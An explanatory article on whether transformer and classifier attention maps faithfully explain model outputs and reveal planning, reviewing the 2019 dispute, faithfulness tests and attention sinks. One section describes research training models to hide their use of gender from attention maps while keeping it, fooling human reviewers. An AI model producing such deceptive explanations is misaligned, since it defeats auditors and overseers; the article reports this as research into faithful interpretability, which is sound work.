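# Whether attention weights explain what language models do, and what they show about planning

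## What an attention weight measures and what a map of weights shows

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes while it processes text. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the information one position takes in that comes from another. Anyone with access to the model can draw the weights as a grid or as lines between words, and the drawing looks like a record of which words mattered to which. Researchers have used such drawings to explain why a model gave a certain output and as evidence that a model prepares for words it has not yet written.

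Attention predates the transformer. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, trace its modern form to a translation system by Bahdanau and colleagues, who added it to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then introduced the first transformer, which dropped the recurrence and used attention alone to relate the words to each other. By 2019, researchers had tools for drawing the weights and were disputing whether the drawings explained anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count this dispute among the early episodes in the study of what happens inside language models.

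### From text to a predicted token

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the models that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes, "Ralph" is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. A map of attention weights has one row and one column per token, so a reader sometimes has to look for a word in two places.

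Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Inside the model, every position in the text starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its token (4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model). The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own: layers read from it and add their results back. After the last layer,

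residual stream = token vector + outputs of all attention blocks + outputs of all feed-forward blocks.

A final matrix turns this sum into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities.

A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention blocks move information between positions, so any information from earlier text that the model uses to predict the next token must have come through attention at some layer. This is the best reason to take attention maps seriously.

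### One attention head, step by step

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. As an example, we can take one head at the position of "slept" in the text "The cat slept".

The head first multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what information to look for, the key encodes what queries are matched against, and the value is the information passed on. In the original transformer, the residual stream had 512 numbers at each position, and each of these vectors had 64.

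Next the head compares the query at "slept" with the key at every position it may draw on. It multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products (the dot product) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*:

score = (query · key) / √*d*

The division keeps the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the vectors' dot product has variance *d*, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the next step almost insensitive to small changes in those scores, which would make the model hard to train.

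The softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose "slept" scores 2 against "cat", 1 against itself and 0 against "The". The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

This arithmetic has consequences that a drawing does not make obvious. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights. A weight of 0.67 on "cat" therefore means that "cat" matched better than the alternatives, but not necessarily that it matched well. Increasing the differences quickly concentrates the weight, and doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first weight to 0.87. The weights always add up to 1, even when the text contains nothing useful to the head. In that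 case the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token such as the first that receives a lot of weight regardless of its meaning.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights. With toy values of (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "slept" and (1, 1) for "The", the sum is about (0.76, 0.33). An output matrix stretches this to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at the position of "slept". For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write everything up to the output matrix as

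Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the stacked queries, keys and values. The attention weights are the softmax part only. What reaches the residual stream also depends on *V* and on the output matrix, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that anyone who reads the weights alone overlooks how large the vectors behind them are.

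### The causal mask

Developers train an autoregressive model on complete texts, with all positions predicting their next token at the same time. Without a causal mask, the head at "cat" could copy "slept" from the position to its right. The mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, the weight on every later position is exactly zero.

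An attention map from an autoregressive model therefore cannot show attention to a word the model has not yet written. If such a model prepares for a later word, the trace must be in what it stores at, or draws from, positions that already exist. Some other models do not mask later positions. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, attends in both directions, and so do masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps.

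### Reading a map by row and by column

An attention map is a grid of all of one head's attention weights for one text. Here is one for "The cat slept soundly". The third row is the worked example, and the other numbers are made up.

| | The | cat | slept | soundly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| **slept** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| **soundly** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

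Each row shows what one position draws on, and its weights add up to 1. The mask lets the first position draw only on itself, so its weight on itself is 1.00 whatever the text. The mask also causes the zeros in the upper right.

A column shows how much weight each position gives to one token. Columns are harder to compare because they don't sum to a fixed total. "The" receives 1.49 in total and "slept" only 0.84, but four rows can give weight to "The" and only two to "slept". The average per row is 0.37 for "The" and 0.42 for "slept", so "slept" receives more per row. Early tokens look important in raw column totals partly because more of the text comes after them.

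Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested how well column totals track a token's influence once the effect of position is removed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 336 heads, they added up the attention each token received over all heads and positions. They then measured influence directly by estimating how strongly the model's output scores react to a slight change in that token's input vector. Across 85 documents, the two rankings correlated at 0.534, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.635 when they also counted the size of what each head copied. Column totals are therefore a loose guide to influence, and only when summed over the whole model. The totals were also similar across models. Among 67 models, each one's profile for a text correlated on average at 0.87 with the consensus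 of the others, so the totals seem unlikely to explain why one model answered differently from another.

The number of maps is also a problem. One forward pass (one run of a text through the model) produces a map for every head in every layer. The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 maps. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 maps, and the largest has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 maps. Llama 3 heads share keys and values in groups, but each head has its own query and so its own map. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model computes about 500 million weights that the mask does not force to zero.

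Nobody looks at all of that, so any published map is a selection or an average. Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) draws each weight as a line from the attending token to the attended one, with thicker lines for larger weights. In its example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, attends mainly to the previous token. Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) includes another GPT-2 head that spreads its attention fairly evenly over the preceding words, apart from the first. A reader who saw only one of these heads would get a quite different idea of the model from a reader who saw only the other. Averaging over heads avoids having to choose one, but it can produce a pattern that no head has. If one head puts all its weight on "cat" and another puts all its weight on "The",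 the average map has 0.5 on each. Most maps also cover a single text, as *AttentionViz* (2023) notes, so the analyst has to go through many texts one by one to find out whether a head behaves the same way on them.

In some recent models, part of the computation has no attention map. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of hybrids that mix ordinary softmax layers with linear-attention layers. The linear layers compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, from which the model cannot retrieve single tokens directly. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such hybrid, with 250 billion parameters. A complete set of softmax maps from such a model would still miss any information that passed through the linear layers.

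### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head's work into two parts that can be studied separately. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and an attention map shows only this part. The value and output matrices determine what information the head copies from those positions and what effect that information has.

Elhage and colleagues' own models show how much this leaves out. These were small transformers with only attention blocks, so one can compute exactly how a head changes the odds of the next token. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The first half of the head makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The second half then raises the probability of words that tend to go with "keep", including "mind" and "bay". But the second half doesn't depend on which token attended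 to "keep", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors. The map shows only a strong weight from "in" to "keep", and it would look the same if the head favoured "bay" over "mind" or lowered the probability of both.

The split also suggests running the model once to record all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models, the output scores then become a weighted sum over the input tokens, which a person can follow term by term. This explains the copying but not why the patterns were as they were, since the procedure takes them as given.

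The answer to that second question can lie in another head. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two layers, continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of C after A B C A B. On the map, the second B attends to C. A head in the earlier layer has already written information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of C contains information about the first B. The query at the second B matches that information rather than anything about C itself. The induction head's map is accurate here and easy to read, but understanding it requires knowing what the earlier head did. By the second layer, a weight on a position is a weight on information from earlier tokens as well as on the token at that position.

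### Methods that go beyond the map

Four other methods come up again and again in the research on attention. Barez and colleagues give definitions and warnings for all of them.

- A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some piece of information, say the grammatical number of the subject, out of a model's internal state. If it succeeds, the information is present there; the model may still make no use of it.
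- **Ablation** removes a component, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average, and measures what changes in the model's output. No change does not prove that the component was idle, because another may have taken over its work.
- **Activation patching** replaces an internal state with the state from a run on a different input. If a state from "The capital of Italy is" turns the answer to "The capital of France is" from Paris to Rome, that state helps to determine the answer.
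- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to an internal state to push the output in one direction. An effect is evidence of causal influence, though the added vector may disturb several things at once.

Probing and drawing a map both leave the model unchanged. The other three methods change part of the computation, so they can test whether a component that looks important in a map affects the output.

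### The two claims

The first claim is that attention maps explain outputs. Vaswani and colleagues suggested this in passing, writing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models"; many of their model's attention heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Brauwers and Frasincar go much further and call each weight "a direct indication" of how much one input vector matters compared with the rest. The claim holds only if the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what caused the output, and a map can look convincing without being faithful.

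The second claim is that attention maps reveal planning, meaning that the pattern of weights shows when a model has already chosen something it will write later and is fitting its current words to it. This claim needs more evidence than the first. A weight records where a head drew information from, but to establish planning, one must also show that the information concerned a later word and that the model used it to produce that word.

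## The text-classifier experiments of 2019 and the dispute they began

In 2019 several research groups tested whether attention maps explain the outputs of text classifiers, which are networks that read a text and choose a label for it, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, a design that transformers have since largely displaced. The numbers below therefore describe an older kind of model, though people still cite them in arguments about current ones.

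Such a classifier has three parts. An encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards), produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds the states up in those proportions. An output layer turns the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question,

prediction = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ))

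where h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states, α₁ to αₙ their attention weights, θ a learned vector and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Each text gets a single row of attention weights, and only the output layer comes after them. If attention weights explain outputs anywhere, one would expect it here. But the weights apply to the LSTM's hidden states rather than to words, and the hidden state at each word also contains information from the words around it.

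### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on twelve datasets. In seven, the model chose between two labels for texts such as film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and IMDB), forum posts about hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries of patients with or without diabetes. Four tested question answering, one with CNN news articles and three with bAbI, a collection of simple made-up stories. In the last, the model decided whether one sentence follows from another.

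For the first check, they used two other measures of importance. A word's gradient is how strongly the prediction reacts to a slight change in that word's input, and they computed it with the attention weights fixed. A word's leave-one-out score is how far deleting the word moves the prediction. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.4, they agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

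The table gives average values of τ for some of the tasks. For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information only about its own word.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
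| IMDB, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The agreement is weak everywhere with an LSTM, and close to nil for the sports posts, but it is much stronger with the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace conceded that many irrelevant words in a text could lower τ by adding noise. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores.

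For the second check, they changed the attention weights in a trained model and kept everything else the same. First they shuffled the weights for each text at random, 100 times, and took the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight.

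Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but give almost the same prediction. They allowed the prediction to change by up to 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the review just mentioned, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" while the prediction stayed at 0.01, so the two sets of weights would lead readers to attribute the same prediction to different words.

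Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, and the adversarial search mostly failed to find very different weights that gave nearly the same predictions. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words decide these cases, so shifting attention away from them removes the evidence for the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" limits its firm conclusions to recurrent encoders. It also grants that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

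### Removing hidden states until the decision changes

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs, rather than the original words, by their effect on the decision. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they again added to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the scaling, the output layer would have received a shrunken sum unlike its training inputs.

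Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and rated reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, with five or ten possible labels. Some models had one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a second over the sentences, and the researchers tested only the second. The rest had a single attention layer over all the words.

Removing the input with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But the two effects were often almost equal, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label in only about 9 to 14% of texts, although the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. One reason, which does not count against attention, is that texts repeat information. If three sentences of a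 question are about sport, removing one need not change the label.

To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith removed inputs one after another, largest weight first, until the label changed. If the weights rank importance well, no other order should change the label with fewer removals. They compared this order with a random order, an order by gradient (how much the decision changes when each weight changes slightly) and an order by gradient times weight.

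Ordering removals by attention weight often beat the random order, but it lost clearly to ordering them by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it won on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. Every order needed many removals. For some combinations of model and dataset, the typical text kept its label until almost nothing was left, and an explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader even if it is accurate.

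The encoder made a large difference here too. With encoders that mix only neighbouring words, the label changed much sooner than with recurrent ones. Without any encoder, it changed sooner still, and the attention weights ranked words about as well as the gradients did, or better. These results and the simple-encoder column in the table above suggest that mixing is a main cause of the trouble. A recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so the model can lose the state at "waste" and still have the information from that word.

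### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with changed weights. They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-way tasks with the same LSTM design.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every hidden state equal weight. On the two news tasks, these versions did almost as well as the normal models. They scored 0.934 against 0.942 at telling hockey from baseball, and 0.960 against 0.964 at telling world news from business news. The scores are F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. If models do almost as well with equal weights, it is no surprise that they also do well with shuffled ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation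 if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied widely from model to model. This makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

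The third test took the weights out of the LSTM and gave them, frozen, to a much simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark words that matter for the task, they should help this model too. In the fourth test, they trained a complete LSTM classifier to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights away from the original's. The training minimized

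change in predictions − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more value on different weights. The table gives F1 scores. Its last row combines the two tests by giving the weights of the adversarially trained LSTM to the simple model.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
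| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB it matched the full LSTM. The simple model had no access to context, so the LSTM's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. This is the best evidence in the dispute that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary.

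Using adversarial training, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a model on each dataset whose weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4 from the original's and whose F1 score was as good as before. So a model can learn quite different weights for the same task, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. The extreme differences found in the earlier search on single texts were harder to reach. On most datasets, the predictions changed more as the weights moved further from the original's, and they changed much more than in that search. SST was an exception, since the weights could move almost any distance without changing the predictions.

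The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The adversarial LSTM for IMDB had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with its weights, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to show that adversarial weights lack information that ordinary weights contain. The result is also consistent with the adversarial LSTM having moved the evidence to other positions, where its own attention layer could find it. The simple model cannot move the evidence, so the adversarial weights would emphasize the wrong words. On anemia the adversarial weights did no harm, perhaps because they had stayed closer to the originals.

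### Swapping weights and learning weights

The two kinds of experiment test different things. When Jain and Wallace swapped the attention weights, they kept the hidden states and output layer of a model that had been using the original weights. An optimizer outside the model chose the new weights separately for each text. There may be no setting of the attention layer that would produce them for one review, let alone for thousands.

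The optimizer's task was also easy, because an average IMDB review in these data has 179 words, and so 179 weights to adjust, while in a two-way task only one number, the prediction, has to stay the same. Suppose the LSTM has spread information about the sentiment so widely that the hidden state at "waste" alone would give a prediction of 0.01, and so would the state at "was" alone. By the formula at the start of this section, any division of the weight between them also gives 0.01. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs tend to point in similar directions. Changing the attention weights therefore tends to have little effect on the weighted sum of these states.

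The shuffling results show that it often made little difference which hidden states the trained models attended to, but not that a model could have learned to rely on other words. Testing that requires training the whole model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, because a single set of parameters must then produce the new weights for every text.

Training the whole model produces a second model with its own hidden states, whose attention map could accurately describe a different computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out that the argument here depends on assuming that two models which make the same predictions also use the same reasoning process. Without that assumption, finding two models with equal outputs and different maps does not show that either map is wrong. They read Jain and Wallace as assuming instead that a single model uses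 similar reasoning whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Neither assumption is obviously true of neural networks.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Much of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible whether or not the model used the word. The difference matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of the reasons. This may be worse than receiving no account, since the judge will believe it.

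Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible story about a decision, accurate or not. By that definition, a second story does not discredit the first, and testing attention maps means asking people whether they find them plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. But Jain and Wallace had said they were studying faithfulness, so this part of the reply mostly addresses a different question.

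Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that even a faithful explanation may be one of several, so attention weights offer *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either would be enough to classify it, a map that highlights only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had foreseen this objection and answered that a model should then highlight all the sufficient evidence.

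The objection works better for some of their examples than for others. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both go to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The adversarial weights shifted attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's, and the answer stayed the same, which is unsurprising because the word is the same. The shift from "waste" to "was" is different, because nobody would call "was" a second reason to think a film is bad. If the hidden state at "was" supports the verdict, it does so because it carries information from other words, and a map that highlights "was" misleads readers about where the evidence came from.

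Both sides had accepted the correlation test, but Neely and colleagues challenged it in 2021. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), they objected that agreement with another measure is a good sign only if that measure is close to perfect. They compared a range of importance measures and found little correlation among them. A low τ between attention and gradients therefore does not show which of the two is wrong. The objection does not apply to Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, because these measure the effect on the decision and use gradients only to find a better order of removal.

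Tests based on removing words are also ambiguous. One common criterion, comprehensiveness, measures how much the output changes when one deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest. Another, sufficiency, measures how close the output stays to the original when one keeps only those words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that these two criteria and a third can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

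Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will always fail on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. The 2019 evidence suits that question better than a yes-or-no one. Attention maps did fairly well on the diabetes data and with encoders that process each word separately, but badly on sports posts with an LSTM.

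### Hiding a word from the map

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) examined a more practical danger, that a company required to prove its model does not use gender could offer misleading attention maps as evidence. They tested whether the company could train a model to use gender without this showing in the maps.

The researchers' main example was a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and most of the male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." became useful clues. The LSTM classifier was 96.4% accurate with the gender words and 93.3% accurate without them. It put 50.3% of its attention on these words, which made up only 6.5% of the text.

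Pruthi and colleagues then added a penalty to the training:

penalty = −λ log(1 − *A*)

where *A* is the share of attention on the gender words. A model with half of its attention there pays 0.69λ, and a model with almost none pays almost nothing. After training with λ = 0.1, the share fell from 50.3% to 0.08%. The accuracy stayed at 96.4%, which is still higher than the model could reach without gender words.

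They showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students who did not know about the work. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated model's highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the original's 3.00. A model trained by the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter hid the influence of gender equally well, but its highlighting scored only 1.00, since it tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word. Three students is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly.

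The models compensated in two ways. Pruthi and colleagues identified them using a task of guessing a person's gender from a Wikipedia biography, where the pronouns alone determine the right answer. When they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the manipulated LSTM still got over 99% of cases right, so its encoder must have copied the information to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. That model had learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, so even a tiny attention weight on them affected the output.

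The trick sometimes reduced accuracy. When they discouraged attention to the film review in a text that also contained an unrelated sentence, the LSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to 60.6%. But it worked on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, even when they penalized whichever head attended most to the forbidden words. They also tried it on small recurrent networks that output a sequence. One that had to reverse a list of words normally put 94.1% of its attention on the word it was about to copy. After training with the penalty, it put 0.01% there and still got 99.8% of the words right.

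The experiments show that an attention map cannot prove that a model ignores something unless one also knows how its developer trained it. They do not show that ordinary training produces deceptive maps. In the original surgeon classifier, half of the attention was on gender words, and the readers drew the correct conclusion from that.

### Whether heatmaps help people

A map could also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. Testing whether maps help people therefore requires experiments with people, separate from tests of whether the maps are faithful.

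Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, randomly assigned 180 people with no background in the field to nine groups. All the participants studied examples of an image classifier's decisions about photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps that highlighted the important parts of each picture, three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how the picture would have to change to get a different label, and one saw no explanations. The participants then had to predict when the classifier would be right or wrong.

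The groups with heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanations. Two of the three other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heatmaps. On a scale of usefulness from 0 to 9, people rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite its title, the study tested heatmaps of images, not attention weights. The classifier was VGG-16, an image network, and the heatmaps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions from gradients or by altering the picture. Akula and Zhu chose images because they wanted a task on which such maps are known to be reasonably faithful. Their result suggests that people may get little out of a heatmap even when it is accurate. It cannot show whether people would do better or worse with a map of attention weights over a text.

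### From one attention layer to many

The case against reading a recurrent classifier's attention map as a list of the words that decided the output is still sound, mainly because of the removal experiments and the evidence that LSTMs move information between words. The title *Attention is not Explanation* claims too much, because the weights helped a model that had no other guidance. The answer also differs by task. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (AIhub, 2020), an article about the work of Wiegreffe and Pinter, cautions against "a one-size-fits-all stance". Chaszczewicz cites Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that the critics and defenders had all tested one type of task and that attention explains more in others.

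Some differences between generative transformers and these classifiers strengthen the case for attention as an explanation, while others weaken it. An LSTM carries information from word to word without attention, which is why some classifiers could still work with equal attention weights. A standard transformer can move information between words only through attention. It may be able to lose single heads, but it cannot work without attention altogether, so the finding that a model barely needs its attention weights does not automatically apply to transformers.

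Swapping attention weights also has wider effects in a transformer than it had in the classifiers, where new weights changed one sum and through it the prediction. Changing a weight in an early layer of a transformer alters the residual stream, and with it the attention maps of later layers. One can swap weights without changing any other maps only in the last layer.

Testing a transformer also requires choosing which attention map to test, because each head has its own, whereas the classifiers had one row of weights per text. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary experiments with models like BERT gave little hope of finding a single layer or head whose weights look plausible to people. Picking the heads with the largest weights does not solve the problem either. According to *Interpreting Transformers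 Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for a task.

A classifier chooses one of a few labels for each text, so a changed label is meaningful. A language model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, and a small disturbance can replace a word with a near-synonym. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too coarse for language models, because almost anything might change the decision. Later tests on generative models had to measure changes in probability instead.

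Two of the problems from 2019 have counterparts in transformers. A small attention weight can have a large effect if it multiplies a large vector, as in the classifier with oversized pronoun vectors. Transformers also mix information from different tokens in every layer, whereas an LSTM does so once, before its only attention layer.

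## Attention sinks, value sizes and mixing across layers

A large attention weight on a token does not always mean that the token has a large influence on a transformer's output. The head may use that token as a default, the value vector that the weight multiplies may be very small, or the token's position may hold information from other tokens. These problems arise from how transformers work, so they affect even models that nobody has trained to mislead.

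### How much weight the first token takes

In most current language models, the largest weights on a map are in the first column. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model went to this marker in a typical prompt. The share of heads that gave it an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the largest.

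Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, reported a similar figure for one of the team's own models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21. Sink strength also varies between heads in the same model. According to *Surgery* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has a strong attention sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

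Leaving out the first column and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 hides how much weight the first token received. Suppose one head gives 0.80 to the first token, 0.15 to "cat" and 0.05 to "slept", while another gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. After rescaling, both heads have 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "slept", although the first gave these words ten times as much weight as the second. A rescaled map that looks clear may therefore come from a head that copied almost nothing.

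### Why the softmax produces sinks

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute the full weight even when it finds no match. If all three positions in a text score −5, each gets a third of the weight. Adding 1 to the softmax's denominator would reduce each position's weight to about 0.007, and the head would add almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that this change cut the first token's share of the attention from 65% to 3.3% in one experiment.

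With the ordinary softmax, a head can get nearly the same result by putting almost all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. Researchers call this a no-op, short for "no operation". Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a model to do this. In the task Ran-Milo studied, each sequence begins with a marker and contains one trigger token. The model has to output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it has to output the average of the token vectors so far, excluding the marker.

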